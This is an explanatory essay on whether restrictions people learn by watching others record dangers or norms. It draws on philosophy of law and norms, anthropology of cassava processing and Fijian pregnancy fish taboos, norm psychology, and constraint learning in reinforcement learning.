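# Are the restrictions we learn from people facts about the world or norms?

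## What separates a factual restriction from a normative one

People learn many of their restrictions by watching what others don't do. A child notices that nobody in the family touches the stove, or a new employee notices that nobody takes the front lift, and each starts avoiding it too, often without hearing a reason. A learned restriction of this kind is factual if people keep it only because they believe the act is dangerous or useless to them, and normative if they keep it because they believe one must not do it. If the act stops being dangerous or useless, people no longer have a reason to keep a factual restriction, but a normative one may still apply. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how a learner could tell which kind it has picked up.

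### The bridge and the ford

A village and its fields lie on opposite banks of a river. A short bridge joins them, but the villagers never use it. Even in winter, they walk a long way upstream to a ford, wade across and come back down the far bank. A newcomer watches this for some weeks and starts taking the ford too, though nobody has told her to or explained why. Then carpenters from the next valley rebuild the bridge in sound oak, and she has to decide whether to use it.

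What she should conclude depends on why the villagers stayed off the old bridge.

They may have feared for themselves, because the planks were rotten and a walker could fall through. In *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of *Norm and Action*, G. H. von Wright (1963) calls such advice a technical norm. His example is that someone who wants to make a hut habitable ought to heat it, which presupposes that the hut will not become habitable without heating. The villagers' version would be that anyone who wants to reach the fields alive ought to take the ford. Once oak planks replace the rotten ones, people can reach the fields alive without taking the ford, so the advice no longer has a basis.

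Or they may have feared for each other. Suppose the old bridge could hold only one careful walker, and nobody at the village end could see whether a pedlar had already stepped on at the other. The village holds that nobody may endanger other people on the bridge. This is an outcome norm, which forbids causing a particular result, and every crossing of the old bridge risked that result.

A third possibility is that the villagers hold that nobody may walk on the bridge, perhaps because an earlier generation dedicated it to the drowned, or because a headman forbade it and never explained why. This is an act norm, which forbids a kind of action whatever its result. The norm may well have started because of a danger. Von Wright discusses the order "If the dog barks don't run", which is normally based on the fact that the dog may attack a person who runs. But he calls that connection accidental.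 Somebody could give the same order without any such fact, and it would still be an order.

Finally, the villagers may avoid the bridge out of habit or because of a mistaken belief. Perhaps the fields once lay beside the ford, and people kept walking that way after the fields moved. Pure habit fits neither definition, because the villagers no longer hold any view about the bridge. Or they may believe the bridge is rotten when it is sound. That restriction is still factual, because the definition depends on what people believe, not on whether they are right. *Norms in the Wild* (Bicchieri, 2016) describes a real case of a mistaken belief. People in some communities think that colostrum, the first milk after a birth, is dirty and dangerous for the baby.

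Bicchieri and von Wright use the word "custom" differently. Bicchieri reserves it for things people do because it meets their needs, whatever others do, such as putting up an umbrella in the rain. Von Wright uses it for social habits that the community enforces. In his country, for example, a guest who doesn't thank the hosts after a meal meets with disapproval. A custom in Bicchieri's sense would leave the newcomer free to try the bridge, but one in von Wright's sense would not.

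All four explanations predict the same wet walk while the old bridge stands, as simple arithmetic comparing the routes can confirm. Their predictions differ when something changes. The table below varies one thing at a time, and the old bridge is still standing in its last two columns.

| Why the villagers avoid the bridge | Carpenters remove the danger | The village repeals the rule | Nobody is watching |
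|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the walker | They cross once they trust the new planks | No change: there was no rule, and the planks are still rotten | No change: they take the ford |
| Outcome norm: do not endanger others on the bridge | They cross, because crossing no longer endangers anyone | They may cross, though some refuse out of conscience | Those who feared a rebuke cross; those who hold the norm as their own take the ford |
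| Act norm: nobody is to walk on the bridge | They still take the ford | They may cross, though some refuse out of conscience | Those who feared a rebuke cross; those who hold the norm as their own take the ford |
| Habit or mistaken belief | They cross, perhaps late, once someone tries the shorter way or looks at the planks | No change, unless the announcement makes people think again | No change: they take the ford |

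The repeal column assumes that somebody can repeal the rule. This is true of laws and orders, which von Wright calls prescriptions. An authority gives them to the people under it, makes them known, backs them with a threat of punishment, and can alter them. An unwritten village rule is closer to what he describes as an anonymous norm. Its authority comes from the whole community, including past members, and it can exist without anyone ever having put it into words. An announcement by the headman may then change little, because each villager also has to believe that the neighbours have stopped minding. Bicchieri describes groups in which most people privately dislike a norm but everyone keeps obeying it, because each person takes the others' obedience for approval.

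A restriction is also harder to repeal when people see it as a moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reviews a line of developmental psychology according to which people judge that moral rules hold whatever any authority says. A villager who sees the rule against endangering a pedlar this way will ignore a headman who repeals it. But the entry also reports evidence that only some cultures distinguish moral rules in this way, so we can't assume that every village does.

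As for the last column, Bicchieri imagines two people, Anan and Dayo, who both say in a survey that a wife should refrain from adultery. Anan means that adultery always comes out and a sensible person avoids the punishment. Dayo means that it is a breach of trust. If people tolerated adultery or could not detect it, Anan could easily change her mind, but Dayo would not. At the river, a villager like Anan crosses the bridge after dark, when no one is watching. A villager like Dayo still takes the ford, but so does one who is afraid of rotten planks, and a newcomer watching both at night could not tell them apart. Seeing who crosses unwatched can identify the people who care what the neighbours will do to them, but it is a poor test of whether a danger or a norm lies behind the avoidance.

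Anan's case also shows that the same restriction can be factual for one person and normative for another. She believes only that her neighbours punish people who break it. It is hard to say how common her attitude is. The Stanford entry notes that people who play a cooperation game once, knowing they are anonymous, routinely cooperate anyway, which suggests that many hold the norm as their own. Bicchieri cites an experiment that points the other way, in which people who might feel guilty about an openly unfair split of money keep all of it when the other party will never know.

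### In force, but not applying

In the first column of the table, which is the case the newcomer faces, the villagers with the outcome norm walk onto the new bridge, and so do the villagers who had only feared for their own safety. This column therefore does not sort the four explanations into factual and normative, because a normative restriction can also end when the danger does.

They have not given up their norm. To see why, it helps to keep two properties of a norm apart. A norm is in force as long as it binds the people it addresses, that is, until an authority repeals it or the community lets it go. A norm applies to a case when the facts of the case meet its conditions. Legal theorists rely on much the same distinction. Carpentier (2018), in *Validity versus Applicability*, uses the example of a taxpayer who asks a lawyer whether a deduction is applicable to her. She is not asking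 whether judges have a duty to follow the tax code. She wants to know whether she meets the conditions. Carpentier calls this conceptual applicability, and calls the judges' duty normative applicability. Moreso and Navarro had earlier drawn nearly the same line, between internal and external applicability, in *Applicability and effectiveness of legal norms* (1997). (Statutes add a complication that a village can do without, because a statute may already belong to the law before it binds anyone. France's new penal code spent more than a year in that condition.)

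Von Wright writes in *The Analysis of Norms*, a later chapter of the same book, that every prescription has a condition of application. An order to shut the window applies only when the window is open, and anyone who understands the order knows this without being told. He calls a norm with no further condition categorical. An order to shut the window if it starts raining is hypothetical. Whoever gives it has to mention the rain, because nobody could work out that condition from the act alone.

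*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) formalizes these ideas for a conversational program that must respect its users' wishes. The program stores each norm as a context, a behaviour and a verdict on that behaviour. A norm is active when the situation satisfies its context, and it covers an act when the description of the act entails the behaviour. In the outcome norm at the river, the behaviour is endangering someone on the bridge. Walking on the rotten span entailed that, or came close enough. Walking on oak does not, so the norm no longer covers the crossing, although the norm itself has not changed. In the act norm, the behaviour is walking on the bridge, so that norm still covers the crossing when the bridge is oak.

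Repeal works differently in this system, where a later permission overrides an earlier prohibition as far as the permission extends. If Karli, the user in the running example, first forbids the program to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the ban still covers every other disclosure. Similarly, a headman who allows funeral processions onto the bridge makes an exception to the act norm and leaves the rest of it in force.

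The outcome norm is still in force. If a flood loosened the new planks, or a farmer drove an overloaded cart onto the bridge behind a pedlar, the norm would apply at once, without anyone having to restate it. The neighbours would be angry with the farmer. If the restriction were factual, they would at most call a reckless walker a fool. Bicchieri makes this point with the example of friends who think that someone ought to diet. They may say so out of concern, but they would not consider punishing the person for overeating.

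Removing the danger therefore distinguishes act norms from other restrictions, but it doesn't distinguish facts from norms in general. If the villagers still wade long after they have had time to notice that the bridge is sound, an act norm is the likely explanation. If they use the bridge, the newcomer learns only that there was no act norm. The village may still have had another kind of norm about the bridge.

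Even the inference to "no act norm" needs care, because the village might have held that nobody is to walk on the bridge while it is rotten. That would be a hypothetical norm in von Wright's sense, and like the outcome norm, it would stop applying when the carpenters finish. Someone who was told the rule would have heard the condition too. The newcomer was never told, and the bridge was rotten the whole time she had been watching, so her observations didn't show that the rule was conditional.

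### State, action, dynamics, reward and constraint

Computer scientists describe situations like this one with a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define these terms formally in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and they apply easily to the river.

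A *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the newcomer is standing, how sound the planks are, and who else is on the bridge. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as stepping onto the planks or turning upstream. The *dynamics* are the rules, possibly involving chance, by which actions change the state. Under the old dynamics, stepping onto the bridge could put her in the water, and under the new ones it takes her across. The *reward* measures how well she achieves her goal, which here is to reach the fields quickly and unharmed. A *constraint* is a limit she must respect even when breaking it would bring more reward. Liu and colleagues write a constraint as a cost with a ceiling. A hard constraint keeps the cost of every course of action at the minimum. A soft one only keeps the average cost below the ceiling, as when a village tolerates a rare crossing.

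Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use the example of a driver crossing a forest. Reaching the far side is the reward, not hitting trees is the constraint, and how the car responds to the controls is part of the dynamics. They note that a constraint can depend on the state alone or on the state and the action together. The two kinds of norm fit this distinction quite well. An outcome norm rules out states in which someone on the bridge is in danger. An act norm rules out the action of stepping onto the bridge, wherever it leads. When the danger is to the walker, the old dynamics and the wish to stay alive are enough to explain the detour without any constraint. The carpenters changed only the dynamics, not the rewards or constraints.

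The question therefore matters for any learner that faces *distribution shift*, where the situations it meets differ from the ones it was trained on. The newcomer learned her route when the bridge was rotten, and now the bridge is sound. If she only memorised the villagers' route, she will keep wading without knowing why. Liu and colleagues note that copied behaviour is particularly hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics. Inferring a constraint instead of copying the route does not remove the difficulty. Qadri and colleagues show that a program that infers the constraint from safe drives learns the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and that set depends on the car as well as the trees. According to the Stanford entry, human learners readily infer that a behaviour is correct merely because it is common, and some psychologists also report a bias towards act-based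 rules.

A learner who mistakes a danger for a norm gives up something useful for nothing, while one who mistakes a norm for a danger breaks a rule that other people still hold. Health workers made the second mistake with colostrum. They treated mothers' avoidance of it as a false belief about milk and ran campaigns to correct that belief, which failed. Bicchieri explains that the practice also depended on what mothers expected other people to do and think. A young woman who accepted every fact in the leaflet still had to answer to her mother-in-law. In one community, the practice changed when a village chief's wife publicly breastfed her children from birth and other women began to imitate her.

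## The view that restrictions record dangers

A newcomer who sees villagers avoid a bridge and cross at the ford will most naturally guess that they know the bridge is unsafe, perhaps because someone once put a foot through a plank. On this view, a learned restriction is stored information about the world. It spares new arrivals from having to discover the danger themselves, and there is no reason to keep it once the information is out of date.

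### Rules as summaries

This view fits what Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, called the summary view of rules. People decide cases one by one using a general principle, such as the principle of utility, which tells them to do whatever has the best consequences. They notice that cases of a certain kind keep coming out the same way, so they adopt a rule to avoid working out the answer every time. The rule only sums up the cases already decided. A blog post on the paper, *rawls and rules* (2010), points out that anyone may therefore keep asking whether the rule is correct and whether to follow it this time. For example, a villager who sees new oak planks may reconsider whether the restriction still makes sense.

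Rawls thought that the summary view fails for practices such as promising. Someone who has made a promise can't weigh only the effects of breaking that particular promise, because without the practice there would be no promise to break. But people can walk on a bridge whether or not there is a rule about bridges, so his objection doesn't apply to the summary view of such rules.

Von Wright's technical norms clarify what the stored information is. The advice to take the ford rests on what *On Norms In General* calls an anankastic statement, which asserts that one thing is a necessary condition of another. Its truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A villager combines the statement with her wish to reach the fields alive and concludes that she ought to take the ford, which von Wright calls a practical inference. The carpenters made the statement false without changing her wish.

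Von Wright also says that scientists correct a supposed law of nature when nature departs from it, whereas authorities first try to correct citizens who break a law of the state. When a restriction only records a danger, the villagers should respond as the scientists do. If someone crosses safely every day for a year, the villagers should revise their opinion of the bridge, and they have no reason to scold her.

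Lawyers have a similar maxim, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex*, which means that when the reason for a law ceases, so does the law. Common-law judges have applied it mainly to rules that earlier judges made. In *Funk v. United States* (1933), the US Supreme Court abandoned the rule that a wife could not testify for her husband at his criminal trial, because the law had since stopped disqualifying witnesses for having a stake in the outcome. Judges are much warier of using the maxim against a statute. The maxim also doesn't specify how completely the reason must cease to apply. A small child might have crossed even the rotten planks safely. Under the summary view, that child would be allowed to cross, but a lawyer could accept the maxim and still hold that the rule stands until the bridge is safe for everyone.

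### Bitter manioc

Anyone can inspect a plank, but some dangers are invisible. The view is more interesting in those cases, because the restriction may record information that no single person could collect.

The standard example is bitter manioc, also called cassava, a root that releases cyanide when people eat it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of what the anthropologist Joseph Henrich wrote about it in *The Secret of Our Success*. Among the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and let the starch and fibre sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

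Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the whole procedure is for removing the bitter taste. She finds that boiling alone does this and also prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning. She saves hours of work and her family seems fine. Years or decades later, they develop goitres or lose the use of their legs, and nobody connects this with her cooking. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that the people who carry it out can't readily infer what each step does. He thinks it arose because people copied healthy and successful neighbours over many generations.

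Measurements of individual steps show how easily a sensible cook could go wrong. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026) collected them for a simplified procedure in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*. Peeling removes at least half of the cyanide. A day's soaking removes about 31 per cent of what is left at that point, and 25 minutes of boiling about 45 per cent. Grating achieves nothing by itself, so a cook who tested it alone would conclude that it was useless. But it breaks up the cells so that an enzyme in the root can act on the poison. For illustration, Fogarty and Hoyle assume that this raises the effect of soaking to 41 per cent. On these figures, a cook who only peels and boils leaves 0.5 × 0.55, or about 28 per cent of the cyanide, while one who also grates and soaks leaves 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.55, or about 16 per cent.

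Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans take much of this on faith. The laborious steps have an obvious use because they make the food less bitter and prevent violent sickness. Only the waiting has no obvious use, and it takes little effort. They asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who did most of the original research, whether the waiting affects the taste. She replied that the mash ferments and makes the bread more like sourdough, which people prefer. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste by eating the bread, and suggest testing this by giving samples to people from other cultures.

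If they are right, cooks would keep part of the procedure even if the roots lost their cyanide overnight. They would soon stop doing the work that removes bitterness, but they would still let the mash sit, because they like the bread. Varieties with little cyanide already offer a similar comparison. Henrich mentions that people typically just boil them. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, note that the Tukanoans have access to such varieties but grow mostly bitter ones. People therefore use the long procedure on the roots that need it, which they can identify by taste.

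People who eat bitter cassava have no clear cue that it is slowly poisoning them. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes konzo, a sudden paralysis of the legs that researchers associate with a monotonous diet of bitter cassava. In the parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where konzo is common, even children without the paralysis show cognitive impairment. A parent would have great difficulty tracing that impairment to a skipped step in preparing the cassava.

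### Fish taboos on Yasawa Island

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, tested the view with better numbers by examining what women avoid eating during pregnancy and breastfeeding in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji. The villagers get most of their protein from reef fish, some of which carry ciguatera toxins. The toxins build up in large predatory fish, and they can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58 per cent remembered at least one case of seafood poisoning.

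The researchers then asked mothers about 17 foods, with 70 answering about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding. More than 87 per cent said that the five foods the researchers had listed as toxic (moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle) were taboo in pregnancy. Fewer than 5 per cent avoided staples such as yams. During breastfeeding, when women need more food, only a slim majority still avoided shark, and most ate turtle. Both are less toxic than the other three.

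To test whether the taboos protect anyone, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and worked out how often the women had had fish poisoning at different times of life.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Mean poisonings per year | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Pregnant | 0.043 | 39 per cent lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31 per cent lower |
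| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61 per cent lower |

The table lists the last 28 weeks separately because nausea puts many women off all fish early in pregnancy. The rates come from memory, and the study had no comparison group because almost every woman keeps the main taboos. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy or breastfeeding might explain the drop, though they add that breastfeeding women report craving fish. The match between the taboos and the toxic species is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on memories of being ill.

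The women could say little about why these foods were taboo. *Adaptive Taboos* (2010), a supplement to the paper, reports that 77 per cent had learned the taboos from their mothers and only 4 per cent mentioned any direct experience. Asked what would happen to the baby, some said that shark gives it rough skin or that moray eel gives it smelly joints. Many didn't know, and a few said that nothing would happen. About two thirds could name a case or two of harm, but many were retelling the same handful of incidents with different details, and for most of the species there were no cases at all. Henrich and Henrich conclude that women first learn the taboo and then hear stories about the consequences.

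Most of the women still expected the community to be angry with someone who broke a taboo, and to advise or scold her. This complicates the view that the study supports, because although the taboos match a real danger, they can't be factual restrictions for a woman who thinks nothing would happen if she broke them. More than half the time, the women said the person scolding would explain that the behaviour could hurt the baby, which sounds like an outcome norm. They didn't expect the gods to punish anybody. So the women may keep the same taboo for different reasons, while the information about toxins is in the pattern of what the whole village eats.

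A simple model in the supplement shows how such a pattern could form without anyone understanding it. Henrich and Henrich suppose there are 20 possible foods besides the staple, ten good and ten bad. Each good food that people eat makes them slightly healthier and more successful, so others become slightly more likely to copy them. Each bad food has the opposite effect. Over generations, the population comes to eat the good foods and avoid the bad ones. Mistakes remain most common with foods that make little difference. Laboratory evidence is mixed on how much understanding helps. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites one experiment in which technology apparently improved without causal understanding and another, using the same framework, in which understanding led to more improvement.

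### Whether anyone would notice that the danger had gone

Suppose the organism that makes the toxins died out on the reef. If the taboos only record a danger, we would expect women to start eating moray eel during pregnancy once they found out that the organism was gone.

One woman could learn very little from her own experience. On a toxic reef, a woman who ignored the taboos and ran the ordinary adult risk of 7 per cent a year would have about a 48 per cent chance (0.93 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a poisoning. If she had started out thinking a safe reef and a toxic one equally likely, ten such years should make her favour a safe reef by only about two to one. If seventy-five women compared notes after a single year and none had fallen ill, they could be far more confident that the reef was safe. The chance of that happening on a toxic reef would be below 1 per cent, if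 we ignore the fact that families share fish. Harm to an unborn child would be harder to detect than either calculation suggests.

The villagers on Yasawa keep testing whether the reef species are poisonous, because adults who are neither pregnant nor breastfeeding regularly eat them. If the poisonings stopped, people would probably notice, but they might not connect this with the taboos, since many of them say the taboos prevent rough skin and smelly joints. The danger from manioc is harder to check. A family that took up the shorter recipe would feel well for years even if the roots still contained cyanide, so they couldn't tell early on whether the recipe was safe.

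It is also hard to learn how far a restriction extends just by watching others. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, describe someone who learns a way of gutting fish and can't tell whether it is for this fish, this species or all flatfish. Teaching the limits by demonstration alone would take endless work, whereas a sentence can state them. They argue that sharing reasons as well as techniques allowed human culture to change much faster. A newcomer who had heard "the planks are rotten" would know to check the planks when the carpenters left. Similar uncertainty may contribute to over-imitation, since some psychologists think children copy useless steps because they take them to be causally necessary.

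A restriction can also disappear while the danger remains. In Bukama, one of the villages the Henrichs studied, about three quarters of the adults work at a resort that opened in 1992. Nobody there mentioned learning taboos from "wise women", whom almost a quarter of women in the other community named. The Henrichs suggest that earning money may have replaced traditional knowledge as a source of prestige. If so, they expect the village's taboos to drift away from the toxic species over a few generations, even though the fish would still be as poisonous.

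### Taboos that do not track danger

Many food taboos have no obvious connection with danger. *Influence of food taboos on nutritional patterns in rural communities in Cameroon* (2020), which draws on interviews with 30 people, lists some that protect health, but also others that express empathy, conserve a resource or reserve it for certain people. An outsider who saw most of a village refuse a meat and inferred that it was poisonous could be wrong, because the villagers who do eat it might be keeping it for themselves.

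The anthropologist Mary Douglas made a broader objection in *Purity and Danger* (1966), arguing against explaining the food laws of Leviticus as early hygiene. Leviticus permits animals that chew the cud and have cloven hooves, so it forbids the pig, which has cloven hooves but doesn't chew the cud. Douglas proposed that the forbidden animals were those that did not fit the accepted categories, and that the laws expressed an idea of holiness as order. She later gave up parts of this reading. Even if avoiding pork prevented some illness, that would not show what the law meant to the people who kept it.

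The Fijian data allow a small test of the two explanations. Henrich and Henrich asked 140 adults how they classified various sea creatures. Over 90 per cent called sharks, rock cod and moray eels fish, so an awkward place between categories can't explain why those are taboo. People disagreed more about octopus and squid, which 44 per cent called fish and 39 per cent put with other animals. Octopus isn't toxic, yet a sizeable minority of women avoid it in pregnancy. In these villages, then, danger explains the taboos that nearly everyone keeps, and something like Douglas's idea may explain one that only some keep. Resemblance probably explains why some women also avoid harmless freshwater eels, which the villagers consider similar to morays. Those women agreed with the consensus on the other foods somewhat less often than the rest did (87 against 93 per cent), so they may have received less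 clear instruction and guessed from the moray.

Defenders of the danger view can reply that a rule may begin as a safeguard and become a norm later. Villagers afraid of the bridge would scold any child who went near it. Those children might grow up thinking that decent people don't walk there, and teach this to others without mentioning the danger. The scolding on Yasawa suggests how this could happen, since it attaches disapproval to an act whose danger many people can't describe.

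This reply is plausible, but it is too easy to apply, because one can imagine a forgotten danger behind almost any taboo. The Fijian study is persuasive because toxicologists had identified the dangerous species independently of what the women avoided, and few taboos have independent evidence of this kind. Accepting the reply also means giving up much of what the view was supposed to establish, since a restriction that has become a norm may outlast the danger. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Frederick Schauer go further and treat some independence from the original reason as part of the definition of a rule.

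### Chesterton's fence

People who want to keep an unexplained restriction often cite a passage from *The Thing* (1929) by the English essayist G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and proposes to remove it. A wiser reformer says he may allow this, but only after the first can explain what the fence is for.

This argument is about missing information. The reformer infers "it has no use" from "I see no use in it", which is a bad inference if he would probably have seen no use even if there were one. Henrich's imaginary mother makes the same mistake with her manioc. The argument is much weaker where a use would be easy to see. The newcomer can examine the new planks and ask the carpenters what they replaced, and as far as danger is concerned, an hour of this may be all that Chesterton's wiser reformer could demand of her.

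The argument doesn't establish how likely it is that an unexplained restriction still protects anyone. On the danger view, people should keep a restriction while the probability that the danger remains, multiplied by the harm that dropping the restriction would then cause, is greater than the burden of keeping it. Chesterton gives a reason not to set that probability at zero. A woman who avoids moray eel during pregnancy misses some good meals but may prevent lasting harm to her child, so even a small probability is enough to justify the restriction. When a restriction takes up a quarter of every working day, people have much more reason to find out how likely the danger is.

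A restriction's age also does not settle whether it records a danger. The University of Notre Dame page raises the objection that cultural evolution favours practices that help people survive and reproduce, which need not be true, moral or efficient. It also quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that someone who follows a tradition without knowing why holds "a dead dogma, not a living truth". An old restriction has at least not ruined the people who kept it, but neither have harmless mistakes like the taboo on freshwater eels.

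Chesterton's condition is also harder to meet than his story suggests. Whoever put up the fence had a purpose and could have explained it, but perhaps nobody ever knew why pregnant women on Yasawa should avoid barracuda. The elders would have told a story about the baby's skin, and the explanation had to come from people who studied the toxins. If Chesterton's rule required a community to keep every restriction until its own members could explain it, some would last forever. It is more reasonable to read the rule as a demand to investigate in proportion to what might go wrong.

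Even a successful investigation would answer only the question about danger. Suppose the newcomer learns that the villagers' ancestors closed the bridge because it was rotten, and she can see that it is now sound. She has met Chesterton's condition, but if her neighbours have since come to believe that nobody should walk on it, she still doesn't know whether she is allowed to.

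## The view that restrictions are norms that outlast their reasons

People who think learned restrictions are norms can accept that many of them began as safeguards against a danger. They deny only that whether anyone has to comply still depends on that danger.

### Criticism and prediction

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished social rules from shared habits. Everyone in a town may go to the cinema on Saturday nights, yet nobody reproaches a neighbour who stays at home. When there is a rule, people criticise anyone who breaks it, and they think the breach itself justifies the criticism. People with this attitude, which Hart called the internal point of view, use the rule as a standard for judging their own conduct and everyone else's.

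An outsider can describe the same behaviour without sharing the attitude. Hart imagined an observer who notices that cars usually stop when a traffic light turns red. He treats the light as a sign that the cars will probably stop, as dark clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. The observer can improve his predictions by noting that the police often fine drivers who carry on, but he still won't know why people think those drivers deserve it. Hart also pointed out that a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if the authorities have no chance of catching him. That would be a contradiction if "obligation" only meant that punishment was likely.

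The newcomer starts out as this kind of outsider. If the neighbours shout at her when she steps onto the bridge, she may conclude that crossing leads to shouting and avoid it as she would avoid a rotten plank. Her restriction would then be factual, like Anan's about adultery.

Joseph Raz, who studied under Hart, described what a rule adds to a person's reasoning. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he gives the example of Ann, who hears about an investment late one evening and has to decide that night. She has a rule against making important decisions when she is tired, so she turns the investment down without judging whether it is good. Raz calls her rule an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on her own view of the investment's merits.

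Excluding a reason is different from giving a rule a lot of weight. If the villagers weighed their rule against the inconvenience of the ford, they would start using the bridge once the detour became long enough, perhaps after a landslide blocked the path. If the rule excludes convenience, they would keep using the ford however long the detour became. A villager might still run across the bridge to save a drowning child, because a rule can exclude convenience without excluding rescue. If the rule also excludes whether the planks are safe, the villagers won't act on the fact that the planks have been repaired.

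### A dog at the restaurant door

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) summarises a theory Schauer sets out at length in *Playing by the Rules*. He treats a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose, and hardly any generalisation fits its purpose exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes responsible fifteen-year-olds and doesn't stop reckless adults.

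One of his examples is a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". Suppose the owner put up the sign because barking dogs were spoiling other people's meals. How the waiter should act depends on whether he treats the sign as a rule of thumb, which only helps him serve the owner's purpose, or as an entrenched rule, whose wording is itself a reason to act.

| Animal at the door | Would it disturb the diners? | Sign as a rule of thumb | Sign as an entrenched rule |
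|---|---|---|---|
| Yapping terrier | Yes | Keep it out | Keep it out |
| Well-behaved guide dog | No | Let it in | Keep it out |
| Bear | Yes | Keep it out | The sign gives no reason to refuse it |

The waiter's response to the terrier doesn't show which way he understands the sign. His response to the guide dog does, because the sign's wording covers guide dogs but its purpose doesn't. The rebuilt bridge is the same kind of case. Schauer argues that a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it in such cases. If the waiter always acts as the purpose requires, he is treating the sign as advice rather than as a rule.

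He also describes positions in between. A waiter might consider the purpose of the sign and the value of having a firm rule, and decide that neither matters much tonight. Another waiter might always give the rule some force, even when its purpose doesn't apply, and set it aside only for a strong reason. He would probably admit the guide dog, because turning away a blind guest is a serious matter, but he would refuse a quiet spaniel. Schauer thinks American judges mostly treat legal rules this way.

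### Complying for the norm's own sake

Schauer explains what it is to have a rule, but not whether people treat the restrictions they pick up from their neighbours as rules. According to an influential theory in psychology, they do so readily and from an early age. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, traces this theory to a 2006 chapter by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who proposed two innate mechanisms. One detects signs that the local community has a norm and infers what it requires. The other stores the norm and motivates the person to comply with it and to punish those who don't. On this theory, people want to follow the norm for its own sake, not only as a means to something else.

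Heyes opposes the theory but lists a good deal of evidence that its supporters cite. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet doesn't do the same thing as an adult. Six-year-olds will accept a loss to punish an unequal division between two other people. Adults in anonymous experiments pay to punish someone who broke a norm, even when they have no stake in the game. People also tip in restaurants they know they will never return to.

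Kelly and Davis (2017) defend a version of the theory in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*. They think that someone who has fully acquired a norm wants to obey it because it is the right thing to do, and wants to enforce it on others, though stronger motives can override both wishes.

Heyes doubts that infants need a special mechanism for norms. She objects that the theory defines norms as rules without explaining what a rule in someone's head would be, if it isn't a sentence. She starts instead from behaviour (compliance, enforcement and commentary) and attributes the early forms of the first two to general learning processes that humans share with other animals. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains early enforcement by the fact that people and animals like what is familiar and find unexpected events unpleasant. Because approved behaviour is usually also common, a child who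 sees a breach is likely to feel bad and become unfriendly. In support, Heyes cites research in which people put in a good mood by an unrelated video donated more and punished less than people made angry by one. She does think that explicit reasoning about norms requires specialised skills, but she thinks children build them by interacting with other people rather than inheriting them genetically.

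One reply, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, asks whether such a broad view of norms would include fruit flies. Female flies that watch others mate come to prefer males of the same colour as those they saw mating, and the preference can spread into a local tradition. If learned conformity were enough for a norm, these flies would have one. Heyes therefore has to say whether a norm also requires enforcement or commentary.

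Her explanation also makes disapproval weaker evidence of a norm. The villagers might frown at the first person on the oak bridge only because they had never seen anyone there, and stop frowning within a month. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, suspect that several mechanisms are responsible, and that these vary between norms and between people. If so, some villagers may frown because they are surprised, and others because they believe using the bridge is wrong.

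Bicchieri gives a different account of why people comply. As Kelly and Davis summarise it, a social norm depends on two beliefs about other people. A villager believes that the others take the ford, and that they think she ought to take it too. She prefers to take the ford only if both are true. Neither belief is about the planks, so the norm can easily survive the repair. But if several respected neighbours crossed the bridge openly and nobody complained, both beliefs could disappear within days, and she would start using the bridge. A villager who keeps the norm for its own sake would go on wading, even alone.

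Kelly and Davis accept this account for the norms Bicchieri describes but think many other norms work differently. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats the disagreement as partly a matter of degree, since most people probably comply from a mixture of motives. One can then ask how much a person's compliance changes when outside rewards and penalties change.

### What a group gains from pointless rules

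Even if people keep norms for their own sake, it is puzzling that they put so much effort into norms that seem to help nobody. The men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, and keep the arrows warm over a fire. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows that hunters carried on nine trips, and the hunters used only nine of those arrows. One man makes his arrows far too long and decorates them with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it.

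In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use this case to introduce "silly rules". A rule is silly in their sense if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the people who keep it. They use a simulation to examine whether a group could be better off with such rules.

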